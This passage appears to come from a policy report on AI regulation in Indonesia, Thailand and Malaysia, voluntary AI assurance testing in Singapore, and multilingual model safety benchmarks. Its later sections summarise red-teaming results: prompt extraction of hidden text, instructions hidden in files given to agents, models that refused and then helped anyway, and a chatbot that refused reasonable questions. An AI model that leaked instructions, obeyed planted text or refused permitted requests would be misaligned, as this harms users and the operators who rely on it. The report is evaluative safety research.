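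Self-assessment under Indonesia's draft regulation could go further than the template in ASEAN's 2024 Guide, which a company can keep in its own files. According to the Jakarta lawyers Fitrianggraeni and Putri, who cite a 2025 version of the draft, companies would have to send the relevant ministry a questionnaire periodically. An official could then see the gap between the imaginary bank's approvals for salaried workers and for market traders. In Mondaq's summary of the January text, however, monitoring "may" take place through self-assessment. Whether the final regulation makes the questionnaire compulsory matters more than how it words the nine principles.

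Under the Indonesian draft, as Mondaq describes it, incident reporting seems to start when somebody complains, whereas Vietnam requires companies to report incidents to the authorities. The Indonesian process would therefore miss harms that users do not notice.

The monitoring rules exempt sensitive defence and security uses, as well as non-commercial testing and research. Ministries and companies would have two years to prepare. If the president signed the regulation in January 2027, they would have until January 2029, in the last year of the roadmap.

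The text may have changed since January. *Indonesia's AI rules to target risks from autonomous systems* (Kurniawan, 2026) reports on an August speech in which the deputy minister, Nezar Patria, described requirements for high-risk systems, including risk assessments from the design stage, disclosures about models, and labels on AI-generated content. Nezar also wanted algorithms to be explainable and auditable. Much of the speech was about AI agents, whose mistakes take effect before anyone can correct them. A duty to assess such systems before launch would add meaningfully to the ministry's powers if someone checks the assessments.

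### The roadmap

The roadmap is mainly a plan for developing Indonesia's AI industry. According to Fitrianggraeni and Putri, the draft includes a Sovereign AI Fund, requires investors to include plans for training local staff, and provides for open sandboxes, where companies can test technology under agreed conditions. A fast-track programme would support systems that predict food prices, screen patients for tuberculosis and detect hoaxes.

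Article 9 creates a task force, led by the communications minister, to coordinate ministries and monitor progress. An entry in the OECD's policy database, *White paper on the National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2026), mentions measurable indicators and periodic reviews. These would track whether ministries carry out the plan, but they might not reveal, for example, that a tuberculosis screening tool was missing patients on islands whose clinics supplied no training data. The health ministry would have to arrange a medical evaluation to find that out.

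### What a presidential regulation can impose

Indonesia's 2011 law on lawmaking ranks presidential regulations below statutes and government regulations. A presidential regulation can carry out existing laws or organise the work of government. It cannot override the data protection law or contain criminal penalties, which are allowed only in statutes and certain regional regulations.

A presidential regulation can still order ministries to collect self-assessments, name a lead authority and set deadlines for guidance in each industry. It is stronger than the circular because officials have to follow it. It has less force over private companies. It can state duties for them, but any substantial penalty would normally need a basis in a statute.

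According to Makarim, the ethics draft does not expressly include sanctions, but Makarim's diagram of the monitoring process has a box for "Imposition of Sanctions". Both could be true if each regulator used the penalties it already has. A bank could then face penalties from the financial regulator, while a start-up selling a companion chatbot might face none.

The ban on unacceptable uses also has no penalty of its own, so it relies on other laws to punish violators. Its facial recognition example covers only surveillance "without a legal basis", so a government that wanted to scan crowds could try to create that basis.

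The older statutes would continue to apply alongside the roadmap regulation and would outrank it. Fitrianggraeni and Putri therefore overstate the regulation's effect when they describe it as a single legal basis that would replace fragmented rules.

### Laws that already apply

The electronic information law of 2008 is the broadest. Parliament amended it in 2016 and 2024. It prohibits various kinds of online content and lets the government block access to illegal material. It also covers "electronic agents", which are automated systems that act on electronic information for someone. The operator generally bears the legal consequences of transactions that its agent makes, unless the user's negligence caused the loss. If a retailer's AI agent accepts an order at the wrong price, the retailer probably cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the software.

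The 2024 amendment added a power that could be more useful for safety. The government can order the operator of an electronic system to adjust the system or take other specified action, and can fine, suspend or block an operator that refuses. On its face, this would let officials order a company to fix a chatbot that gives children dangerous advice. The power applies to known problems, though, and does not require the company to look for problems before launch.

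A 2020 ministerial regulation requires private online services that serve people in Indonesia, including many foreign ones, to register with the ministry, which can block those that do not. In July 2022 the ministry temporarily blocked the payment service PayPal and the games platform Steam for missing the registration deadline. It has since used its blocking powers against AI services.

Registration gives the ministry some influence over developers that have no office in Indonesia, as long as they care about a market of more than 280 million people. But a company only has to describe itself and its service to register. It does not have to submit test results, so registration does not make a chatbot safer. Blocking has no effect on a model that a local company has downloaded and runs on its own computers.

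The 2022 data protection law comes closest to regulating how AI systems make decisions. People can object to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. Organisations must assess the impact of high-risk processing, which includes processing specific personal data and making significant automated decisions. The maximum administrative fine is 2 per cent of annual revenue, and the law can apply to companies abroad whose processing has effects in Indonesia.

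The bank should already have done an impact assessment, whatever happens to the ethics draft, because its loan tool uses financial data. A rejected trader would find it harder to use the right to object, because the bank could point out that a loan officer made the final decision.

The law's main weakness is that Indonesia has been slow to create the authority meant to enforce it. The regulation to establish that authority was still a draft in 2026, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Indonesia's PDP Law Updates*. Makarim advises companies that they could face enforcement under the data protection, electronic information and copyright laws even if the ethics regulation has no sanctions. This reading of the statutes is right, but a fine of 2 per cent is unlikely while the authority that should impose it does not exist.

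### The financial regulator's AI guide

Indonesia's Financial Services Authority (OJK) published a guide to AI governance for banks in April 2025. It covers how banks should oversee AI systems and manage their risks from development to use. In 2023, OJK had worked with industry associations on a code of ethics for AI in financial technology companies.

The banking guide is not directly enforceable because OJK did not issue it as a regulation. But OJK has a binding 2022 regulation on banks' use of information technology, which covers governance, risk management and outside suppliers. If the imaginary bank never tested its loan tool, OJK could treat this as a failure to manage technology risk under that regulation and use the guide to explain what it had expected.

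MAS uses the same approach in Singapore. It depends on inspectors who understand AI well enough to ask for the right records, and little public evidence shows how often OJK's inspectors ask for them. The guide also covers only the financial industry, so a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool from a developer that also supplies banks answers to different officials under different rules.

### The arguments over delay

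Officials are moving carefully mainly because they fear burdening innovation. In October, Nezar said that the government first needed to map developments comprehensively so that its approach would not become "overly burdensome". In August, he argued that uniform rules would crush innovation in low-risk AI while doing too little about high-risk systems. Hammam Riza, who heads KORIKA, a research and industry body involved in the drafting, made a similar case a year earlier. He saw no need to rush into hard law, according to VOI, an Indonesian news site.

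Nezar's point in August is a good argument for risk classes, which the draft already has. The argument for mapping first is weaker, because the ministry would learn from self-assessments and incident reports which systems companies use and what goes wrong with them. The government could require those early and leave the more expensive duties until later.

There is also a case for rules that are easy to revise. In September, Nezar said that a policy lasting up to ten years might be too slow to change, according to Antara News' *AI Roadmap designed for 5-year period to track tech change* (2026). This favours a presidential regulation over a statute, since a president can amend a regulation without parliament. But a draft can also go out of date before anyone signs it. The first draft of the roadmap was ready in August 2025, and AI agents have spread widely since then.

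Jakarta also came under pressure from large US technology companies as the rules neared launch, according to Juwita's June report, but it is not clear that this pressure caused the delay. In public, American business has asked for particular kinds of rules and has not opposed having them. Torres, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, calls the effort to finish the roadmap regulation timely and wants AI rules to be proportionate, focused on capabilities and based on a system's intended use.

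Rules based on intended use tend to put more duties on the bank or hospital that applies a model and fewer on the company that trained it, which is often American. This can be sensible, because the bank knows its customers, but thirty deployers may each have to find the same fault in one general-purpose model. The US government also has some influence. Indonesia made commitments on data transfers in a February 2026 trade agreement with the United States, as Rajah & Tann Asia note, but these do not cover the testing of AI systems.

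In September, The Jakarta Post's editorial *Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future* (2026) made the opposite complaint, that the government's plans are too weak. It called relying solely on executive orders and administrative decrees "fundamentally insufficient" for a technology this consequential. Presidential regulations have limits that support this criticism. They cannot create an AI offence, and a later president can replace them without a vote.

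But a statute might take years, and Indonesia's experience with data protection shows that much work remains after one passes. A presidential regulation and a statute are also compatible. According to Kurniawan, the government intends the regulation as an initial framework and plans to draft a comprehensive AI law afterwards. If the regulation keeps being delayed, the law could be delayed too.

Neither kind of instrument would solve the problems that experts raised in *Indonesia's AI regulatory ambitions will face enforcement realities* (Kuniawan, 2026): unclear risk definitions, overlapping compliance duties and unresolved questions about who would enforce the rules. The overlap may get worse. *Antisipasi Serangan Agen AI, Komdigi Siapkan Regulasi* (CNN Indonesia, 2026) reports that in November the ministry was preparing another regulation in response to cyberattacks by AI agents. A bank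 that uses an agent could eventually have to satisfy the ethics regulation, the cybersecurity rules, the data protection law and OJK, each with its own forms, while no single official is responsible for whether the agent works.

### Thailand's draft AI bill

Thailand started earlier, in 2022, when the government drafted a decree that sorted AI systems into risk classes, much as the EU did. In 2023 it consulted on a separate bill to promote AI innovation. The Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA), which leads much of this work, combined the two aims in draft principles for an AI law and put them out for consultation in May 2025. It is unclear how far the bill has advanced since then, and later drafts may differ from the principles.

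Under the principles, sector regulators, rather than the law itself, would decide which systems in their industries are high-risk or prohibited. The central bank could classify credit scoring as high-risk, for example, and health officials could do the same for diagnostic tools. People who know the industry would make the decision, but the stricter duties would not apply to a system nobody had classified, and a companion chatbot has no obvious sector regulator to classify it.

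Providers of high-risk systems would have to manage risks in line with recognised international standards and report serious incidents. Deployers would have to ensure that people can oversee the system, keep logs, check the quality of input data and tell those affected. Most of this resembles ASEAN's advice to deployers, but it would be legally binding.

A foreign company providing a high-risk system would need a legal representative in Thailand. This would give officials someone to contact and serve with an order, but not access to the model or its training data. As in Vietnam, a developer whose model is built into someone else's product might not count as the provider.

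The principles also provide for sandboxes, where companies could test systems under a regulator's supervision, with some legal protection if they followed the agreed conditions. A sandbox could improve safety if the regulator sees the failures and can block the release of an unsafe system, but it could reduce safety if companies use it mainly to avoid rules while they gather customers. The effect would depend on the conditions, which regulators would have to write.

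The principles would be enforced mainly through orders to stop providing or using a system that breaks the rules. They seem to leave the size of any fines open. Like Vietnam's suspension power, an order to stop would worry a large foreign developer more than a modest fine would, but regulators may hesitate to use it against a product that thousands of businesses depend on.

### Thailand's interim guidance

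ETDA has published voluntary guidelines on AI governance for executives and on generative AI for organisations. It also runs a centre that advises organisations on AI governance. A hospital can use the guidelines to decide who should approve a chatbot and what staff may type into it, but ETDA cannot penalise a hospital that ignores the guidelines.

The Bank of Thailand has more influence. In 2025 it issued guidelines on AI risk management for the financial firms it supervises. They cover board and management responsibilities and controls on how firms develop, test and secure AI systems. Like MAS and OJK, it can ask about AI during ordinary supervision, so banks have good reason to follow the guidelines before any AI law exists.

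Thailand also has a working data protection regulator, which Indonesia lacks. In 2024 the regulator fined an online retailer 7 million baht, roughly US$200,000, over a data leak. The case did not involve AI, but it gives Thai companies that feed customer records into a model more reason to expect the data protection law to be enforced against them.

### Malaysia's AI Governance Bill

Malaysia is moving from guidance to legislation too. Its science ministry published voluntary national guidelines on AI governance and ethics in September 2024, and the government is due to table an AI Governance Bill in parliament in early 2027. Until the bill passes, companies in Malaysia can ignore the guidelines, though existing laws, such as those on data protection, still apply. For deployed models, the main questions are whether the bill will require companies to test before launch and report incidents,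 and whether it will provide for an authority with the staff and power to order repairs. Malaysia will also host the secretariat of the ASEAN AI Safety Network, so its choices could have some influence on neighbours that are still drafting rules.

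## What companies report about adopting voluntary guidance

Most public evidence on whether companies in Southeast Asia follow AI guidance comes from the companies themselves. It shows that some test their AI systems carefully and find real faults. The evidence on whether they fix those faults is much weaker, and the evidence on whether ASEAN's guidance influenced their actions is even weaker.

### Surveys of companies

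Surveys could reach companies that would never volunteer for a case study, but most measure how companies use AI and few measure how they check it. In May 2024, three months after ministers endorsed the 2024 Guide, The ASEAN Magazine's *The ASEAN Economic Community Digest* (2024) reported that 80 per cent of surveyed businesses in the region were in the early stages of adopting AI. It gave no sample size or question wording, and a business can adopt AI without testing it. The same article praised the Guide for leaving implementation details to companies and local regulators, which makes it more important to find out how companies implemented it.

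The consultancy Deloitte surveyed nearly 900 senior leaders in 13 Asia-Pacific markets for *AI at a crossroads* (2024) and scored their organisations on an index that combined policies, skills, controls and monitoring. About nine in ten fell short of the top level. Deloitte sells advice on AI governance, so it has a commercial interest in finding that companies need more of it. The index also combines written policies with actual practice, and a senior leader may not know whether anyone tested a chatbot before launch.

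The wording of a survey question can matter more than the size of the sample. The imaginary bank with the loan tool could truthfully say that it has a policy on responsible AI and that it tests its systems for bias. Researchers would have to ask what the last test found, and what the bank changed afterwards, to learn that it found a 25-point gap between salaried workers and market traders and launched the tool anyway. No known public survey includes this question for a representative sample of Southeast Asian companies, or measures how many of them use the 2024 Guide.

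Voluntary reporting schemes collect more detail, but from fewer companies. The G7 countries launched one in February 2025 for organisations that build or use advanced AI. By April, 19 organisations had submitted reports, according to *Shaping trustworthy AI* on the OECD's website. They came from countries including Japan, the United States, Germany and Korea, but none of the countries listed is in Southeast Asia. Companies with good practices are the most likely to volunteer, so the reports make typical practice look better than it is. *G7 HAIP report insights for AI governance and risk management* describes "a cultural shift towards voluntary transparency", but the 20 organisations it covers are weak evidence for one because they all volunteered.

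### The 2024 Guide's six use cases

The six use cases in Annex B of the 2024 Guide describe practices in more detail than a survey would, but they contain very few results.

| Organisation | What it reports doing | Result shown | Where the practice came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aboitiz, a Philippine conglomerate | Assesses risk before development and again before deployment; a committee vets AI decisions | None | Its own group policy |
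| EY, a global professional services firm | Rates models as high, medium or low risk and monitors them after launch | None | Its own global framework |
| Gojek, an Indonesian ride-hailing company | Tests models against fixed benchmarks before launch and watches for declining accuracy | None | Its own engineering process |
| UCARE.AI, a Singapore start-up | Has medical advisers and hospital clients check its predictions of hospital bills | 82 per cent accuracy | Singapore's Model Framework |
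| Smart Nation Group, Singapore | Requires approval before trials with outside users and before full release | None | Its own guidelines for government teams |
| Ministry of Education, Singapore | Reviews monthly accuracy reports on a learning system | None | A project announced in November 2019 |

Gojek's case gives the clearest account of a test. The company runs each new version of a model on the same data and deploys it only if the results vary by less than a set amount. ASEAN doesn't publish the threshold or report whether any version failed. Gojek uses the model to choose which customers get discounts, so a mistake would cost the company money but probably wouldn't hurt anyone badly.

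Under the Smart Nation Group's approval process, government teams can experiment freely among themselves, but need a central group's approval before they let other people try a language-model product, and again before they release it to everyone. The case study doesn't include a count of the products sent back, which would make it easy for an outsider to check whether the group ever withholds approval.

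UCARE.AI's 82 per cent accuracy figure is hard to interpret because ASEAN doesn't say how close a prediction had to be to count as accurate. It also doesn't break the figure down by type of patient. If most errors involved patients with complications, the tool would be least reliable for those facing the largest bills.

This case is still the most useful of the six for judging influence, because the company reports that it aligned its practices with Singapore's framework to win hospitals' trust. That suggests voluntary guidance can shape what a company does when its customers care about the result. However, the account is self-reported and concerns Singapore's guidance rather than ASEAN's.

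Only the education ministry's case describes a change prompted by feedback. Teachers wanted more control over what the system showed students, so the next version was to let them add their own materials. This was a sensible improvement, but it did not correct a safety fault.

ASEAN chose these six cases to illustrate the guide, so it was unlikely to include an organisation that tried similar measures and gave up. Three of the six are from Singapore, where companies and ministries had years of earlier guidance to draw on. The cases are therefore a poor basis for estimating what a mid-sized lender in Laos does.

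### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

Singapore has produced better evidence by having outsiders test real products. In February 2025, IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. According to the foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), the pilot matched 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications. The applications included a hospital's tool for summarising medical reports, a bank's email generator and an airport chatbot. Nearly all were already in use, though some were only available to selected users.

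About half of the 33 organisations were based in Singapore, and the rest in Canada, France, Germany, Hong Kong, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. No other ASEAN country appears on the list, although one of the chatbots was for clients in Malaysia.

Each deployer chose the risks that worried it most, and the tester then designed tests for some of them. Inaccurate answers were the most common concern, followed by breaches of industry rules and harmful content. Testers seldom relied on standard benchmarks alone. They simulated unusual situations in ten cases, wrote application-specific questions in nine, and used red teaming in seven. Fourteen used a language model to grade at least some answers, usually with people checking samples of its grading.

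Most test runs were small, at a few hundred cases. If a chatbot answers 300 realistic questions without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, a chatbot that answers 5,000 questions a day would give 50 bad answers daily.

Rare faults take far more prompts to detect, and even specialists can underestimate how many. In a contribution to the main report, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI estimates that catching a 0.01 per cent failure with 99.99 per cent confidence takes about 10,000 prompts. If each prompt independently has a one-in-10,000 chance of triggering the fault, 10,000 prompts would reveal it only about 63 per cent of the time, and reaching 99.99 per cent would take roughly 92,000.

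Teams in 13 of the 17 cases also reported trouble finding or creating suitable test data. Many teams spent 50 to 100 hours on the whole exercise over two to four weeks, which is manageable for a bank but a lot for a ten-person start-up.

### What the testers found and what changed

IMDA and the foundation wanted to learn how companies choose and run tests, and did not ask to see the results. The published case studies therefore cover the methods in detail but are vague about the findings.

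The worst published findings about a publicly available service concern a road-safety chatbot on a multinational insurer's website. The testing firm, Verify AI, sent the chatbot about 160,000 queries. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Public Road Safety Chatbot* (2025), it frequently made things up and often refused reasonable questions about safety. The case study doesn't report that the problems were fixed. It also doesn't name the insurer, so drivers who rely on the chatbot can't know that it did badly.

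Verify AI spent 38 hours on the testing, the insurer spent about eight, and the paid models used to write test questions cost less than £1,000. Time and expense are therefore weak reasons for a large company not to test at all.

Changi Airport's chatbot, AskMax, is the best-documented attempt to fix problems and test again. One tester sent it about 27,000 adversarial prompts. The AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) describes a plan to measure the chatbot's behaviour, improve it and measure again. The case study contains no scores from either round, so outsiders can't tell how much the improvements helped. The testers also had no accepted standard for how robust a public chatbot should be, and the airport judged the results against its own expectations.

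The same problem came up with Assure.ai, a customer-service chatbot for large companies and government agencies. Its developer, Fourtitude, worried that a foreign language model might not understand Malaysian laws and customs on race and religion. It wrote 68 test questions, which the testing firm AIDX turned into 680 attacks. The AI Verify Foundation's *Assure.ai Customer Service Chatbot* (2025) presents the results only in disguised form and notes that an attack success rate is hard to interpret without a comparison. A rate of 8 per cent, for example, could be good or bad depending on how similar chatbots did and how this one did the year before. The foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) lists a 2026 Fourtitude project on guardrails tailored to each country's rules. The earlier tests may have prompted that project, but the compendium doesn't establish this.

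CheckMate, a volunteer-run service that checks suspicious messages for scams, resisted many kinds of attack. The AI Verify Foundation's *On-demand Scam and Online Fact-checker Using Agentic Workflow* (2025) attributes this less to the choice of model than to design choices such as reviewing inputs and outputs separately and allowing only single-turn exchanges. This is encouraging for deployers that rely on foreign models. Standard benchmarks were a poor guide to the service's robustness.

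The pilot became a permanent scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. KBTG, the technology arm of the major Thai bank Kasikornbank, submitted a chatbot that answers employees' questions about insurance and benefits. The chatbot was supposed to give facts but not advice. The testing firm Vulcan ran 1,276 test cases, combining 11 threats with 29 attack techniques and four ways of writing Thai and English. The chatbot named particular shares when asked which were best to buy, began to describe its own internal workings, and showed bias against people from rural areas, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Jingjai*.

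An IMDA official told GovInsider that KBTG had expected a routine check. GovInsider's article, *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026), called the result a wake-up call for the bank. KBTG's staff worked on the project for about four weeks, partly after the tests had finished. They may have spent some of those weeks on repairs, but neither account reports any.

Companies may well have fixed more than they reported, because nobody asked them to report fixes. The AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) lists what participants should make public, including the risks they considered, their methods, practical difficulties and the hours they spent. The list does not include fixes, and the scheme explicitly keeps test results confidential. Participants can also exclude regulators, and they get no certificate at the end.

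Confidentiality probably persuades companies to take part. A bank that expected its chatbot's failures to be made public would stay away, and nobody would learn from them. The AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that the programme had supported tests of 30 applications by mid-2026. The organisers could publish how many of the 30 had a serious fault, how many of the deployers changed something, and how many applications then passed a second test, without naming any company.

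In May 2026 Singapore also announced a scheme to accredit AI testers. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, participants in the pilot had asked for accreditation and for common standards that would lead two testers examining the same system to the same result. Accreditation should make a test report more trustworthy, but it doesn't oblige a company to commission one or act on it.

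At least one company credits the guidance. CREX, whose platform helps to report emissions, found that its AI could invent figures. It tied the system's answers to a verified database, added human checks and tested repeatedly. According to IMDA, adopting its Starter Kit helped CREX to formalise this approach. This is close to what voluntary guidance is supposed to achieve, but IMDA has an interest in publicising such cases, and CREX might have fixed the problem anyway because its product depends on accurate figures.

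### Whether the big developers keep their promises

Researchers have checked the voluntary promises of large AI developers more systematically than anyone has checked the use of ASEAN's guides. These developers supply many of the models that Southeast Asian deployers build on, so whether they keep their promises matters in the region too.

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies accepted eight commitments negotiated by the White House. The commitments included testing models before release, reporting their limitations and protecting the weights of unreleased models from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed scoring guide and rated each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. Companies did especially badly on protecting model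 weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A company that scores zero may still protect its models well, because companies have good reasons to keep security arrangements private, and excellent secret protection would get the same score as none. The study therefore measures how far outsiders can verify companies' promises rather than how far companies keep them. Still, a promise is much less useful to a bank choosing a supplier if the bank can't verify it.

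At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, later joined by four more, agreed to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. Each framework was to explain when a model's risks would become intolerable and what the company would do to stay below that point. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Publication is the easiest promise to check. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds, but outsiders can seldom judge whether they keep this promise because each company sets the thresholds and usually does most of the measuring.

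Even simple commitments can be interpreted differently. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published safety information about it some weeks later. In August, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, while Google maintained that it was honouring them. The dispute depended largely on whether an early "experimental" version counts as a release.

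These are some of the most closely watched technology companies in the world, and they employ people to write safety documents. Most lenders and clinics in Southeast Asia are not tracked by journalists or researchers, so they face less outside pressure to follow guidance they never signed. Some may still do better than the big developers, since a loan tool is much easier to test than a general-purpose model.

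### What a study of the guides would need

A convincing study would have to include companies that didn't volunteer, test their systems independently, and measure them before and after the guidance reached them. Loan tools would be a good place to start. Researchers could draw 200 lenders at random from central banks' licence registers and have independent testers run the same applications through each lender's tool. The applications would come from past borrowers who repaid in full, so that differences in repayment couldn't explain a gap in results between salaried workers and market traders.

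Half of the lenders, chosen at random, would then get free help to apply the 2024 Guide. A year later the testers would repeat the exercise with new applications. Suppose the average gap in approvals falls from 25 points to 15 among the lenders that got help, and from 25 to 18 among the others. If the study had looked only at the first group, the guide would appear to have reduced the gap by 10 points. The comparison suggests that 7 of those points would have occurred without the help, perhaps because developers improved their products, and that the help accounted for about 3.

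The experiment would have weaknesses. The guide is public, so lenders in the second group could use it too, and the study would measure the effect of help with the guide more than the effect of the guide itself. Many lenders may also buy from the same few developers, so a single update could change dozens of tools at once, and testers would need to record which version each lender was using. They would also need central banks' support, because the lenders most worth testing are the most likely to refuse.

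If each test took the 46 hours that the insurer and Verify AI spent on the road-safety chatbot, testing 200 lenders twice would take about 18,400 hours, or roughly a year's work for ten people. A shared set of test applications should reduce that considerably.

MAS's new guidelines for financial institutions would be cheaper to study because they have not yet taken effect. Researchers could test a sample of tools in Singapore and a neighbouring country before the first stage begins in October 2027, and again after the second begins a year later. This would measure the effect of guidance backed by a strong regulator, which is easier to detect than the effect of ASEAN's guides alone. Researchers would have to start by mid-2027 because they could not collect the baseline once the first stage begins.

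## How models behave when tested in Southeast Asian languages

Since late 2024, academic researchers and government institutes have tested dozens of models in Southeast Asian languages and published the scores. Companies seldom publish scores from tests of their own chatbots. On common kinds of harm, such as help with fraud, the best commercial models in these tests were almost as safe in the region's more widely spoken languages as in English. Many models that anyone can download were less safe, and most models did worse when a request concerned local customs, beliefs or politics.

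### How a safety test works

Testers send the model a list of requests, some harmful, such as asking for help with a scam, and others harmless, such as asking how to report one. A safe model will refuse the harmful requests or steer the user elsewhere. A judge decides whether each reply is a refusal, a harmful answer or an acceptable one.

The main figure is usually the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer. A model that refused every request would get the best possible score, zero, but would be useless. To detect this, testers can also count how many harmless requests the model refuses.

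Testers can translate requests from English into Thai or Malay, or have local people write them. Translation lets testers compare a model's responses to the same request across languages. Local writers can include harms that an English-speaking author would not think of, but their requests then need translating into English for the same comparison. A person who speaks the language can judge the responses, or another language model can do so more cheaply.

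*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) tested three models on harmful and harmless requests in English and Thai. The models refused between 89.5 and 97.9 per cent of the harmful requests in English, and between 71.3 and 92.8 per cent in Thai. They rarely refused harmless requests in either language, but did so slightly more often in Thai (1.2 to 2.4 per cent) than in English (0.4 to 2.0 per cent). The models seem to have been worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in Thai, because if they had only been more permissive, they would have refused fewer harmless requests as well.

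### Singapore's red teaming challenges

In November and December 2024, IMDA and Humane Intelligence, an organisation that runs public tests of AI, brought together 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology from nine Asian countries, five of them in ASEAN. More than 300 other people took part online. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*, they looked for cultural stereotypes in four models:

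- Anthropic's Claude 3.5
- Meta's Llama 3.1 70B
- Cohere's Aya 23 8B
- a 9-billion-parameter version of SEA-LION, a family of models that the research programme AI Singapore adapts for the region's languages

The experts acted as ordinary users, not attackers, and wrote in English and their own languages. In half a day they collected 1,335 biased answers, 86.1 per cent of which took only one message each to elicit. Gender bias was the largest category, at 26.1 per cent.

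Regional-language messages produced 69.4 per cent of the biased answers and English ones 30.6 per cent. These figures are shares of all biased answers, so they do not show how often the models failed in regional languages or in English. If the experts had sent 2,000 messages in their own languages and 900 in English, nearly identical failure rates would have produced the same split. IMDA acknowledges that participants' language skills affected the split and treats the results as indicative.

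The second challenge, in January 2026, produced proper rates. More than 80 participants from 14 countries, including every ASEAN member except Timor-Leste, tried to make simulated applications leak hidden text (IMDA, *Challenge Report*, 2026). They attempted the same seven tasks in English and in a regional language. The applications ran on Google's Gemma 3 27B or on SEA-LION v4, which AI Singapore built from Gemma.

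IMDA sorted the attacks into four broad kinds and calculated how often each succeeded. The first kind showed the largest gap, succeeding 21.59 per cent of the time in English and 52.54 per cent in regional languages. The second succeeded 48.15 per cent of the time in English and 58.90 per cent in regional languages, while the third hardly differed, at 46.28 and 47.25 per cent. The fourth succeeded more often in English, at 37.56 per cent, than in regional languages, at 26.26 per cent. The regional figures are averages for all 14 countries, so they include Chinese, Hindi, Japanese and Korean as well as the languages of Southeast Asia.

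These rates do not estimate how often a real bank's chatbot would leak data, because some of the simulated applications had almost no protection and participants had trained for the exercise. Participants also did the same tasks in both languages, so what they learned in one could help them in the other.

The results for single languages are anecdotal. One participant spent more than an hour trying 58 techniques to get the hidden text in English, but got it at once in Khmer, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). The Vietnamese team found a weakness that let them finish the easy tasks within half an hour, but it worked much less well in other regional languages, such as Malay. A good result in Vietnamese is therefore poor evidence about Malay, so testers have to check each language separately.

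### The joint tests by government institutes

AI safety institutes and other government bodies have tested models together through what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Singapore was the only ASEAN country to take part in the two exercises described here, and it led the multilingual one.

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages, of which only Malay is native to Southeast Asia. The full set had 699 requests covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override a model's instructions. The participating institutes translated most of the requests into the other nine languages, and native speakers checked the translations. Human judgments overruled those of an AI judge.

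Averaged across all languages, one model gave acceptable replies 85.1 per cent of the time and the other 73.7 per cent. The report does not identify which model got which score. Scores in every language were within about 10 to 15 points of the English score. The models were weakest at resisting attempts to override their instructions, especially in languages other than English. On privacy, English scored below the best other language, by 8 points for one model and 14 points for the other.

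The models' safeguards were generally less effective in Malay than in English. The models sometimes warned the user or refused, then gave the harmful help anyway. Some replies switched to Indonesian, English or Japanese. But the annotators found that refusals weren't consistently stricter in either language, and the Malay reply was sometimes more cautious.

Both developers have also released newer models since the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) first appeared in February 2025.

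In a later exercise, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*) tested two models as agents, giving them 156 tasks in each of nine languages and simulated tools such as email and banking software. Some tasks were openly malicious, some hid a malicious instruction in a file or web page, and some were innocent but easy to carry out unsafely. The larger model passed 33 to 57 per cent of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one passed 14 to 35 per cent. The larger model did better in English than in most other languages, but the smaller one did not.

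The pass rates make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent task or could not complete it. Such failures were common, at about 30 per cent in English. The testers had deliberately used few guardrails. With 156 tasks, a two-point gap between languages is about three tasks.

None of the nine languages was Indonesian, Malay, Thai, Vietnamese, Filipino, Burmese, Khmer or Lao. The 2026 challenge included a few simulated applications that could use tools, but there is no comparable public test of agents carrying out ordinary tasks in those languages. This gap is serious because an agent that misunderstands a request in Thai can act on it, for example by sending money, before anyone reads its reply.

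### What the regional benchmarks found

The broadest benchmark for the region is *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at AI Singapore, Google and VISTEC, a Thai research institute. It contains 21,640 samples in English, Indonesian, Malay, Thai, Vietnamese, Filipino, Burmese and Tamil. One part consists of general requests, machine-translated and then corrected by people. For another part, native speakers wrote safe and unsafe requests about 1,338 local topics, in both English and their own language.

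The table shows the percentage of replies that an automated judge rated safe, for harmful and harmless requests together. The regional figures are averages across the seven regional languages.

| Model | General requests: English | General requests: regional | Local topics: English | Local topics: regional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9 | 83.6 | 83.2 | 70.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.7 | 86.4 | 84.5 | 71.7 |
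| SEA-LION v3 70B (built on Llama) | 96.3 | 94.2 | 91.3 | 80.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 94.8 | 95.2 | 88.9 | 84.7 |
| SEA-LION v4 27B (built on Gemma) | 95.3 | 94.3 | 88.1 | 83.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.9 | 98.4 | 86.7 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.4 | 97.2 | 92.2 | 87.1 |

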